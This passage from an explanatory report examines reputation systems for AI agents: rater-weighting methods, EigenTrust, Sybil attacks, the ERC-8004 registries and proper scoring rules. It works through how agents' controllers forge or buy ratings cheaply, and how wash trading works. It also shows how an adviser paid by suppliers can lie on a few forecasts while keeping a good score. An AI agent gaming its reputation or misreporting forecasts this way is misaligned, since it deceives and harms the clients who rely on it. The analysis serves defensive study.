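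With TRAVOS, a method Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, a client judges raters by how well their earlier ratings matched its own experience. Suppose a rater reports that an adviser is right 90% of the time. The client looks up ten earlier occasions when this rater said something similar about an agent that the client then used. If only five of those interactions went well, the client gives the new report little weight. BLADE, from the same year, goes further by learning how a rater's reports relate to the client's experience. A rater that consistently praises bad agents and disparages good ones is then quite informative, because the client can reverse its reports.

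Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles (2019), in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish*, compared TRAVOS with several rivals and with their own simpler method, ITEA. ITEA takes a weighted average of the raters' reports and, after each outcome, reduces each rater's weight in proportion to how wrong that rater was. In their simulation, one client chose among ten agents whose success rates ranged from 10% to 90%, relying entirely on reports from 100 raters. Each rater had already dealt with each agent about 300 times, so the honest ones knew the success rates well. The researchers made 40%, 70% or 90% of the raters dishonest and counted how many of the client's interactions failed before it had 50 successes.

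Even when 90% of raters reported only failures for every agent, just 15% of interactions failed under ITEA and TRAVOS. That is close to the best possible, since the best of ten agents drawn in this way would still fail about 14% of the time on average. The tests differed, so this result can't be compared directly with Cairn's collapse at 50%. Raters that report failures for every agent lower all ten scores by the same proportion without changing their order, so a client that only wants the best agent can still find it. But ITEA's estimates of the success rates were off by 0.38 on average here, and a client that compared them with a fixed threshold would have rejected good agents.

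Selective slander did much more damage. These raters told the truth about agents that succeeded less than half the time, but reported that every better agent always failed. Failures under ITEA stayed at 16% when 40% of raters did this, but rose to 59% when 70% did. ITEA takes a weighted average of the ratings, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets about 0.9 from the honest 30% of raters and almost 0 from the rest, which averages 0.27. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time gets 0.40 from everyone. The client picks the second agent, finds that the slanderers described it accurately, and never tries the first. As with Cairn's strict filter, the client never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

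TRAVOS did little better, with 52% failures, and a method called ACT had 25%. HABIT, which also models how groups of agents behave alike, did far better than the others against this attack but clearly worse almost everywhere else. ITEA's main advantage was speed. It took 0.23 seconds of computing time for fifty interactions, against 11 for TRAVOS and 54 for MET, another leading method. Parhizkar and colleagues also showed that such tests can easily mislead. An earlier study had found that MET beat TRAVOS, but it used only one distribution of good and bad agents. Averaged over 100 random distributions, the two did about equally well, though either could do better on a particular distribution. Most of the designs for AI agents have so far been tested only in this way, on populations that their designers invented.

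All these methods need outcomes that the client has observed itself. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) presents a way to weight raters without such outcomes. Community Notes is the system through which users of X attach corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. Its standard model treats a rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's quality, a term for whether the rater and the note lean the same way politically, and noise. Goyal and colleagues multiply the quality term by a number for each rater, which is high if the rater's verdicts follow quality after adjusting for politics and leniency. Raters with a high number get more influence.

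On 45 million real ratings of 365,000 notes, this model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means closeness to the verdict that many more ratings would give, since nobody has a list of which notes are truly good. The result is based on a large body of real human ratings, which most of the agent designs lack. But if a majority of raters coordinated their verdicts, the model would reward agreement with their shared verdict.

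Johnson's protocol carries a similar danger because an agent's reputation rises when it votes with the eventual majority and falls when it votes against the majority. In a simulation with 100 agents, weighting votes by reputation raised the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance by 3.2 percentage points under moderate attack and 6.9 under heavy attack. Making agents commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's raised that share by 8.2 to 8.6 points. A client with limited resources may therefore gain more from keeping its raters independent than from working out how much to trust each one.

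### Trust passed along a network

A new client knows few raters, but the raters it knows may know others. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003 for file-sharing networks, passes trust along such links, much as Google's PageRank ranks a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. In the version that Johnson uses, each agent divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them, giving none to any agent with which its experience was bad on balance. An agent's score is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the agents that give it. At the start of each round, the system also adds a fixed share to the scores of agents chosen in advance.

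Take three agents, X, Y and Z, where the client knows X and chooses it as the starting point. X has had three good experiences with Y and one with Z, so it passes ¾ of its trust to Y and ¼ to Z. Y has had one with each of the others and passes ½ to each. Z has dealt only with X and passes everything to X. The fixed share is 0.2, all of it for X, and the other 0.8 flows along the links. The scores x, y and z then satisfy

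x = 0.2 + 0.8(½y + z)
y = 0.8 × ¾x = 0.6x
z = 0.8(¼x + ½y) = 0.44x

The three scores add up to 1, so x = 1/2.04 = 0.49, y = 0.29 and z = 0.22. A computer finds these values by repeating the calculation. If it starts with all the trust at X, the first round gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the second gives 0.60, 0.12 and 0.28, and the changes shrink after that. More than half of Z's score comes through Y, which the client has never met.

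Parhizkar and colleagues left EigenTrust out of their comparison because it assumes that there are some agents everyone knows to be trustworthy, and that a rater is equally reliable whomever it rates. A rater that lies only about its competitors breaks the second assumption.

Now suppose that nobody chooses a starting point, and the system divides the 0.2 equally among all identities. The scores become 0.41 for X, 0.31 for Y and 0.27 for Z. Z's controller then registers three Sybil identities, each of which reports good experiences only with Z. Nobody vouches for them, but each receives a sixth of the 0.2 and passes most of it to Z. Z rises to 0.29 and Y falls to 0.25, so Z overtakes Y without doing better work.

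Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if, as Traupman puts it, relabelling the agents leaves the reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings counts. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can do better by creating extra identities. No symmetric function meets this condition because a controller can register a copy of every agent in the network and have the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The two halves then look identical, so a symmetric function has to score the copy of the best agent as highly as the best agent itself.

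Choosing a starting point breaks the symmetry. If trust starts at X, a copied network gets nothing, because no trust flows into it from X. The three Sybil identities in the example would also get nothing and have nothing to pass on. But this alone does not make EigenTrust Sybil-proof, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes. Suppose Z stops vouching for X and gives all its trust to one Sybil identity, which gives all of it back. Trust that used to return to X now circulates between Z and that identity. Z's score rises from 0.22 to 0.32, the highest in the network, and the Sybil identity gets 0.26.

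A stricter rule scores each agent by the strongest chain of trust leading to it from the starting point, where a chain's strength is the product of the shares along it. Y scores 0.75. Z gets 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through Y, so its score is 0.375. Z can't raise this score by creating Sybil identities, as long as honest agents don't vouch for them, because any chain through a Sybil identity has already passed through Z, and a longer chain is never stronger. Cheng and Friedman gave general conditions under which scores built from paths or flows of this kind are Sybil-proof. However, Z can still pass its 0.375 on to a hundred Sybil identities, so a client that counted names instead of looking at the best score would be misled as before.

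Starting points have drawbacks. Two clients with different starting points get different scores for the same adviser, so a directory can't display a single public score, and somebody has to calculate scores for each client. An able newcomer scores zero until someone connected to the starting point tries it. If the starting point vouches for others carelessly, its mistakes affect every other score. A shared list of trusted agents avoids the separate calculations but gives whoever draws it up considerable power over who gets business.

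Later work has looked for weaker guarantees that keep more of the information. An earlier proof held that, under three requirements, no mechanism can prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that this proof fails under a stricter definition of the attacker's benefit, and proposes conditions under which a mechanism can resist Sybil attacks. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* allows some attacks to succeed but limits the harm. Its protocol caps the damage that each malicious or incompetent user can do, and the worst-case loss to an honest user does not depend on the number of users. Both results are theoretical, and a per-user cap still gives a controller a reason to have many identities.

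### Scores for separate subjects

An agent can earn a high score from work quite unlike the client's task. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes one agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, and another that has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. A client wants an audit of a program that handles $10 million. If the client pooled all the ratings, the first agent would have a Beta score of 0.92 and the second about 0.86, so the client would choose the agent with less audit experience.

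Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record, or reputation card, for each type of task. Each card also notes how thoroughly the work was checked. In their example, the first agent has also done ten security tasks, but only automated scanners checked those, whereas human experts reviewed the second agent's 30 audits. The client would therefore choose the second agent, or ask the first for a larger stake. The paper presents a design but no implementation or experiment, and it leaves open how to measure the strength of a check and how to give new agents their first cards.

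Splitting a record also leaves less evidence for each part. Adviser A has 75 good ratings out of 90, for a score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the suppliers came from nine industries and A did equally well in each, it would have nine records of ten ratings, each with a score of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The client could see whether A seems weak in one industry, but it would need far more ratings to rely on the difference.

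*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) is designed to avoid this by letting related subjects share evidence. It spreads reputation through a network as PageRank does, but gives each agent a list of 384 numbers instead of one score. A language model converts the text of each interaction into a list of the same length, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Each interaction then passes on reputation mainly in its own subject. To find an adviser, the client converts its question in the same way, multiplies the resulting list by each agent's list, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is high for agents with a lot of reputation in the question's subject. An agent that knows both medicine and statistics can rank well for questions about either without having its record divided between them.

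Seliuchenko tested this on 50 invented agents in eight fields. Across ten questions, 78% of the agents ranked in the top five came from the right field. An attack by two agents in the same field as their targets lowered this share to 74%, and other attacks did not lower it. The drop is tiny, just two of the 50 places in the ten top-five lists. The measure also counts any agent from the right field as correct, good or bad, so ranking a fraudulent medical adviser first among medical advisers would not lower it. The two attackers did rank low overall, at 39th and 42nd. The amount of data mattered more than the choice of formula. Raising the number of interactions with readable text from 70 to 156 increased the share from the right field from 68% to 78%.

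If a client averages an agent's scores, the agent can offset a poor score by inflating another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* specifies, but does not implement, a system called MagMell that uses the lowest score instead. An agent with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would then be rated 0.3 rather than 0.7, and raising its higher scores further would not help. In simulations with invented data, networks of fake identities and colluding groups lost rank under this rule once they cheated more than a little. But the rule also made the ranking of honest agents reflect their quality less accurately, because one low score was enough to pull a good agent down.

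## Forged and paid-for ratings

A controller that runs its own raters can write whatever ratings it likes. In the example of the 90 suppliers, A has a Beta score of 0.83 and D has one of 0.70. If D's controller adds 70 forged good ratings, D overtakes A. The forged ratings would cost 19 cents in total at the median fee for recording a rating on the Base blockchain in 2026.

Shilling means praising or disparaging something because of a hidden interest. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied it in systems that suggest films or products to a user by finding other users with similar tastes. They distinguished attacks that promote an item from attacks that demote it. To promote a film, an attacker registers fake users, has them rate many other films in an ordinary way so that they resemble real users, and has them give the chosen film the top rating.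 The system then recommends the film to real users whose ratings are similar. A public score for an agent is usually easier to attack because it averages everybody's ratings, so the fake users don't need to resemble real ones.

### ERC-8004

The largest public collections of ratings for AI agents follow ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard with transferable identities discussed earlier. People from the Ethereum Foundation, the wallet maker MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that lists its services. The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant to hold verdicts from independent checkers, who might, for example, repeat a job. The standard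 does not cover payments.

The rules on who may rate an agent have changed since the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). In that draft, an agent authorised a client to rate it when accepting the client's task, and the ratings were stored in files outside the blockchain. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept the authorisation and put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain. The version that went live on Ethereum in January 2026 dropped both the authorisation and the scale. Anyone with a wallet (an address controlled by a secret key) can now rate any agent that the wallet doesn't own or operate, and the rating can be any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

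Authorisation prevented strangers from disparaging an agent that had never worked for them. It didn't stop a controller from praising its own agent, because the controller could authorise its own wallets. It presumably also let agents avoid ratings from clients they expected to be critical, so dropping it had a benefit as well as a drawback.

The registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings, but it does not assign an official score. The client can limit the average to certain raters and to one label, such as "quality". The later draft warned that Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. According to the draft, other organisations would build systems to judge the raters, and the standard would contribute by making the ratings public in a common format. On this view, nobody was supposed to rely on the average of all ratings. The live version calculates an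 average only if the client names the raters to include. However, a client can easily get around this by asking the registry for a list of everyone who has rated the agent and sending that list back.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong and colleagues, acknowledges that the standard leaves scoring to others. The researchers examine whether the stored ratings could serve as a signal of trust, and what problems a scoring system built on them would have to overcome. They sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after receiving comments. Their recommendations in the October 2026 version are still for a future revision of the standard.

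### What the registries contain

The study covers Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026. Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and ratings, the files they linked to, and payments made through x402, a protocol programs use to pay each other small sums in a digital dollar. They found no validation registry in operation on the three main networks, so clients there had only the ratings to rely on.

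| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Most registrations are placeholders. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC. Many placeholders still have ratings. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no registration file, so a client looking them up would not find out what they did.

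In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% had never received a rating. Agents seldom rated other agents. OB-David suspects that Ethereum's high fees discourage activity and that the blockchain may therefore not be representative. Clients and agents may also often deal with each other without recording it.

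Xiong and colleagues set four conditions an average rating must meet before a client can rely on it, and the ratings failed all four. Ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile raters must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must reflect a real interaction that others can verify. Manipulating the average must cost more than it brings in.

### Ratings on different scales

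The first condition can fail even when all raters are honest, because the standard lets them record anything from satisfaction to response times. Suppose one rater gives an agent 90 for quality and another enters a 1 just to record that the agent was reachable. The average is 45.5, although both raters were satisfied. On Base, 732 entries record revenue, with a mean of about 1,640. An agent with one revenue entry of that size and one rating of 80 would average 860.

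A client can average only the ratings that share a label, but those ratings may still use different scales. Ethereum has 19 entries labelled "review". Half of them are 4 or lower and a quarter are 86 or higher, evidently because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A 4 could be very good or terrible. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that gives each label a unit and a permitted range, plus one standard label for an overall rating.

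They also compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, so their BSC scores hardly distinguish one from another. Their Base scores ranged from 40 to 100. A low correlation is to be expected when one set of scores varies so little, so it is weak evidence about the Base ratings.

### The price of moving a score

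An average without limits on the individual ratings is extremely easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

brings the average to any target τ. For ten ratings averaging 80 and a target of 90, the required rating is 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190. The most heavily rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

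If no rating can exceed a ceiling M, the forger needs more than one. After k ratings at the ceiling, the average is (nm + kM)/(n + k), and setting this equal to τ gives

k = n(τ − m)/(M − τ)

An agent with ten honest ratings averaging 80 out of 100 would need ten forged ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90 (k = 10 × 10/10). The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so the ten would cost about $0.03. Reaching 95 would take 30 forged ratings and cost $0.08, and reaching 99 would take 190 and cost $0.51. The number needed also grows in proportion to n, the number of honest ratings, so an agent with 1,000 honest ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 forged ones to reach 90, which would cost $2.70.

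Most agents have far fewer ratings than that. The median agent on each blockchain could reach a score of 90 with one top rating, so the median cost of reaching 90 was the fee for one rating, which was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum.

To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments that each agent on Base had received. Among agents with at least one confidently attributed payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of the attack. This comparison is rough, because an agent's past income is not what it would gain from a higher score, and the fee for a rating does not include the cost of setting up new wallets. The study also did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a forged score, and with typical incomes of 70 cents, there was little to steal. The figures do establish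 that forging is nearly free, and it would stay so if the same agents handled thousands of dollars.

### Ratings without evidence of a transaction

Raters can attach a file with evidence that they used the agent, such as proof of payment or a task number, but hardly any do. On Ethereum, 40 of the 3,058 ratings included such evidence. On Base, about 800 of nearly 123,000 did, and on BSC none did.

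Raters might have used the agents without attaching anything to their ratings. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether the Base raters had ever made a payment that looked like an x402 payment on the blockchain. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Even if they had all paid the agents they rated, only 5.1% of the ratings would be backed by an x402 payment.

Some of the other 94.9% may be genuine, because a rater may have used a free service or paid by another route. A developer in the standard's public discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, describes companies whose agents pay through a regulated custodian. The custodian's key signs the payment, so the agent that bought the service has no payment history of its own. Genuine ratings like these may be rare, but a client looking only at the blockchain can't distinguish them from ratings by someone who never used the agent.

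### Who writes the ratings

A new wallet usually needs a little money for fees before it can rate anyone. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on back to the origin. They grouped raters with a common origin, including across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybil identities. The flagged raters made up 73.5% of all raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BSC and 90.6% on Base. Once their ratings were removed, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base had no ratings left. Another table in the same version of the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%, but in both tables most rated agents on BSC and Base lost all their ratings.

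Shared funding is evidence of coordination, but not proof. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet, and a platform may send new users money for their first fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders because many are shared infrastructure, but they don't mention excluding exchange wallets, so some flagged raters may be unrelated. A careful controller can also escape the test by funding each wallet from a different source. The true share of Sybil identities could therefore be higher or lower than the reported figures.

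The behaviour of particular groups is more convincing. On BSC, 20 raters with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases, and on their busiest day they averaged one rating every 14 seconds. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. Eighty independent clients would be unlikely to behave like this.

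Coordinated ratings are not always meant to deceive clients, though. If they were advertising, they should raise the scores of the agents they rate. On Ethereum, among agents that offered a service and also had ratings from unflagged raters, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 15.9 points. On BSC, they lowered scores by a median of 9 or 10 points. For Base, the paper's two tables give different reductions, 0.2 and 9.0 points. Flagged raters on Base also rated agents without a registration file as readily as agents that offered something. This looks like a program working through the whole list, and the study does not establish who benefits.

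*ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet* reports more obvious shilling on another blockchain, Celo. By its account, three agents had raised their scores with 431, 936 and 437 puppet wallets. The agent with 936 puppets had an average score of 98 in the registry, but the project estimated 35 after filtering out the puppets. The project promotes its own scoring method, and nobody else appears to have confirmed its claims, but one would expect this pattern where fees are low.

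### Medians and limits on each wallet

Xiong and colleagues recommend restricting every rating to a fixed range and replacing the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out the most extreme ratings. Suppose that the ten honest ratings in the example above are all exactly 80. A single rating of 190 no longer has any effect, and even nine ratings of 100 leave the median at 80. A tenth raises both the median and the average to 90, and an eleventh raises the median to 100 but the average to only 90.5. A median resists a minority of forged ratings better than an average does, but a majority can set it to any allowed value. At Base prices, forging enough ratings to outnumber the existing ones for the agent with 1,552 ratings would cost $4.19.

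ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a data service, lists 236,802 rated agents in a live count from about the start of December 2026. Of these, 217,859 (92%) have exactly one rater, so a forger who supplies that single rating sets the agent's median. The same count attributes 34% of all 911,582 ratings to ten addresses.

Counting only one rating per wallet for each agent removes repeat ratings. One wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. On BSC, this rule would reduce the 21,863 ratings from the group of 20 to about 2,800, but that still leaves about nine for each of the 312 agents they rated, more than the average BSC agent has in total. The rule would hardly affect the 80 wallets on Base, because they had already spread their ratings over many agents. To give an agent more counted ratings, a forger would need more wallets, which are cheap.

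A scoring system can also ignore wallets that have done little besides submit ratings. The Celo project excludes any wallet with fewer than five transactions, because each puppet there had made exactly two, one to receive money and one to submit the rating. Forgers can evade this rule once they learn the threshold. Most of the 80 wallets on Base would pass, because they had made eight transactions before they submitted their ten ratings.

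### Limits on each controller

It would be better to limit each controller's total influence, however many wallets it uses. Xiong and colleagues propose grouping raters by common funding or verified identity, capping each group's influence, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to every wallet in the owner's group. If ten honest ratings average 80 and ten forged ratings of 100 count as one, the overall average rises only to 81.8.

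Once forgers know the rule, however, they have a reason to hide the connection, for example by funding each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. The scoring system must then either ignore shared exchange funding and count all ten forged ratings in full, or make honest customers of the same exchange share one vote with the forger. Verified identities avoid this problem but bring back the burden of checking who is behind each agent. Grouping by funding is still worth doing because it would have caught much of the forgery up to May 2026, but it will probably catch a smaller share of forgers once scores depend on it.

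How a score uses such a warning also matters. Quicknode, a blockchain company, ranks ERC-8004 agents with its *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, which gives 50% of the weight to ratings, 20% to resistance to Sybil attacks, and 15% each to validation and reliability. Where no validation registry exists, the other weights rise in proportion, to about 59%, 24% and 18%. An agent with full marks for ratings and reliability but zero for Sybil resistance would then score 76 out of 100, even though its ratings may be forged. It makes more sense to multiply the rating component by the share of ratings that seem genuine, or to discard suspect ratings before computing the score.

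### Proof of payment and wash trading

Xiong and colleagues also want each rating to refer to a real transaction, such as a completed payment. A forger then has to pay the agent as well as the rating fee. But if the forger's controller also owns the agent, it is paying itself and loses only the fees. In financial markets this is called wash trading, where a trader buys from itself to fake demand. The blockchain still shows a genuine payment followed by a rating from the wallet that paid.

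In the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, another developer presents a system that computes reputation from completed payments, disputes and lost deposits instead of opinions. The developer argues that nobody can fake this reputation because every entry is a blockchain transaction, but the same person can be both buyer and seller in a real transaction.

Proof of payment can still make forging ratings much more expensive. Suppose that the ten honest clients each paid the agent $100, that ratings count in proportion to the amount paid, and that an escrow service, which holds the money until the work is done, keeps 1%. To raise the average from 80 to 90, the controller has to send $1,000 through the escrow. It can send the same $100 through ten times, paying $10 in fees. That is over 300 times the original three cents, but still cheap if the higher score brings in a few hundred dollars of business.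 Raising the escrow fee would make wash trading more expensive, but honest clients would have to pay the higher fee too.

The few proofs of payment in the registries are hard to interpret. Of the 770 ratings on Base with a declared proof, 713 (92.6%) came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is no indication of honesty, because the registry doesn't check it and raters can enter anything. But 669 of the proofs contain the code of a payment that took place, and at least 612 of these came from flagged raters, since only 57 of the 770 ratings came from unflagged ones. The payments may be wash trades, or the raters may have copied the public codes of other people's payments. The raters may also be genuine customers whose wallets happen to have a common funder, in which case the test for Sybil identities was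 wrong about them.

Xiong and colleagues suggest verifying that the payment went to the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating appeared. This would stop raters from inventing payments, and also checking that the rater made the payment would stop them from citing someone else's. But 668 of the 669 payments had gone to the same escrow service, which later pays the seller at an address that doesn't match any agent's registered wallet in the data. The wallet check would therefore reject nearly all of them, including any honest ones, unless the escrow service certified which client paid which agent. Companies that pay through custodians would need similar certification, and clients of free services could not give a valid rating.

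Even perfect verification would not detect praise that a controller buys from real clients. The controller could refund the price outside the blockchain to anyone who leaves a top rating. The raters would be different people with separate sources of money, and each would have made a genuine purchase. Xiong and colleagues suggest that raters could deposit a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes their rating, but a jury would struggle to show that a satisfied customer was lying.

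### Choosing the raters

The remaining defence, and the one intended in the standard's design, is for the client to decide whose ratings count. If it counts only the ratings of 20 raters it has reason to trust, a forger can create a million wallets without changing the result. The forger would have to corrupt one of the 20, or get a puppet onto the list by having it rate other agents honestly for a while. Choosing starting points in a trust network protects a client in the same way.

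But trusted raters will not have rated most agents. Raters on Ethereum had rated an average of 2.5 agents each, so 20 typical raters would cover at most 50 of the 32,343 agents registered there. On Base, where the average is 9.3, they would cover at most 186 of 50,985. Professional raters could test many more agents, and Ethereum expected the standard to lead to networks of auditors. They would need to be paid, and if the money came from the agents they rate, the client would have to ask who is paying for each auditor's favourable opinion, as it does with D.

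## Scoring advice against what happened

A client that keeps the forecasts it receives can compare them with the outcomes itself. It doesn't need raters, so forged ratings can't affect the result, and it can take into account how confident each adviser was. But it needs a formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into a score, and the most obvious one rewards advisers for exaggerating their confidence.

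### Rules that reward honest forecasts

The obvious formula measures how far each forecast was from the outcome, counting an on-time delivery as 1 and a failure as 0. C gave all 90 suppliers a 70% chance. It missed by 0.3 on the 63 that delivered on time and by 0.7 on the 27 that did not, an average of 0.42. D, which the suppliers pay to say 95%, missed by 0.05 and 0.95, an average of 0.32. D scores better, although 70% was exactly right for the suppliers as a group. An adviser that believes the chance is 70% would do best under this formula by reporting 100%.

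Squaring each miss before averaging removes the problem. The result is the Brier score, for which lower is better. An adviser that believes the chance is q but reports p expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p equals q, so the adviser does best by reporting what it believes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a scoring rule proper if an honest report achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if only an honest report does. Paying every forecaster $5 regardless of the outcome is proper but gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

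The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) uses as its standard example. The score is −ln of the probability the adviser gave to what happened, so lower is better. The expected score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q.

| Adviser | Average miss | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
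| C | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.32 | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| 50% for every supplier | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both proper rules rank A first and D last. D does worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes. B ties with A because it copied every one of A's forecasts, so no score of this kind can distinguish them.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong adds 1 to the sum that the Brier score averages, but it makes the logarithmic score infinite, whatever else the adviser got right. The logarithmic score therefore suits a client that one false certainty could ruin. For most other clients the Brier score is more practical, because one typing error would not outweigh a long record.

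Both rules assume that an adviser tries to maximize its expected score, but when a client hires only the best scorer, advisers try to outscore each other instead. Suppose ten advisers all believe that a supplier has a 70% chance of delivering, and the client will hire whichever scores best on that one forecast. If nine report 70%, the tenth has a 10% chance of being hired if it also reports 70%, but a 70% chance if it reports 71%. Exaggerating helps less over a longer series of questions, because exaggerated forecasts score worse on average.

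### How many outcomes the client needs

A is clearly better than C over 90 deliveries, but the client would like to know this sooner. It can measure A's lead on each supplier by subtracting A's squared miss from C's.

| A's forecast | Outcome | Suppliers | A's squared miss | C's squared miss | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | on time | 54 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 90% | failed | 6 | 0.81 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
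| 30% | on time | 9 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.40 |
| 30% | failed | 21 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The lead averages 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.24. After n settled questions, the standard error of the average is 0.24/√n. The expected lead equals two standard errors when √n = 2 × 0.24/0.08 = 6, so the client needs about 36 outcomes. After nine outcomes, C would still be ahead about 16% of the time.

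Even 36 outcomes will often be too few. The lead will be smaller than expected about half the time, so the client has only an even chance of seeing a gap of two standard errors by then. For an 80% chance, it needs about 73 outcomes. A and C also differ a great deal. If two advisers were half as far apart, with the same scatter, the client would need four times as many outcomes. The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent. If a port strike delays 20 suppliers at once, those 20 deliveries provide little more evidence about the advisers than one would.

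A client that chooses the adviser with the best record also has to allow for luck in that record. If 100 advisers, all as good as A, each forecast 90 deliveries of their own, the best Brier score among them would probably be about 0.07, but the client that hired that adviser could expect 0.13 from then on. A controller can exploit this. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten outcomes, so if the controller registers 1,024 advisers and has each predict a different sequence with complete confidence, one of them will have a perfect record, and the controller can retire the rest. The client can protect itself by using one set of outcomes to pick an adviser and a fresh set to estimate how good that adviser is, or by asking how many other advisers the controller has run.

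### An adviser that lies on a few questions

Suppose a fifth adviser, E, knows as much as A and reports honestly on 95% of questions, where it scores 0.13. The other 5% concern suppliers that pay it. Each of them really has a 30% chance of delivering on time, but E says 95%, and its expected score on each is (0.95 − 0.30)² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.6325. Its overall score is

0.95 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.6325 = 0.155

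This is comfortably better than C's 0.21, although C never lies.

Whether the client should mind depends on the size of the orders. Suppose it gains $100 from an on-time delivery and loses $300 from a failure, so it should order only when the chance of on-time delivery is above 75%. Over 1,000 questions, E's honest forecasts lead to about 633 orders that make $60 each on average, or $38,000 in total. Its 50 paid forecasts lead to orders that lose $180 each on average, or $9,000 in total. The client still makes $29,000, whereas with C it would make nothing because it would never order. But suppliers will pay most for a lie about a large order. If the 50 orders are ten times as large as the rest, they lose $90,000, and the client loses $52,000 overall. The Brier score is still 0.155, because it counts every question equally. Weighting each question by the amount at risk raises it to 0.30.

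E's lies are hard to detect in its overall average score. Even if the client could compare E with an otherwise identical honest adviser on the same questions, it would need about 235 outcomes before the expected gap reached two standard errors. If it knew which suppliers were paying E and looked only at those, it would need eight. Knowing who pays an adviser can therefore help the client more than a long record. Without that information, the client could still notice that only 15 of the 50 suppliers with a 95% forecast delivered on time. E can avoid this by forecasting 90% for those suppliers, as it honestly does for 633 others. About 86% of the combined group would then deliver on time.

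A proper scoring rule does not prevent any of this, because it only makes honesty the best way to get a good score. E loses 0.4225 points on average for each lie. If a point on one question is worth $10 to E in future business, a supplier can buy a false forecast for a little over $4.

### Testing one adviser, and comparing two

A client with only one adviser has no other Brier scores to compare, and a single score is hard to judge because it also depends on how predictable the events are. Even an expert can't expect to score better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses. Economists have therefore looked for a test that an expert who knows the true chances will pass and an ignorant forecaster will fail.

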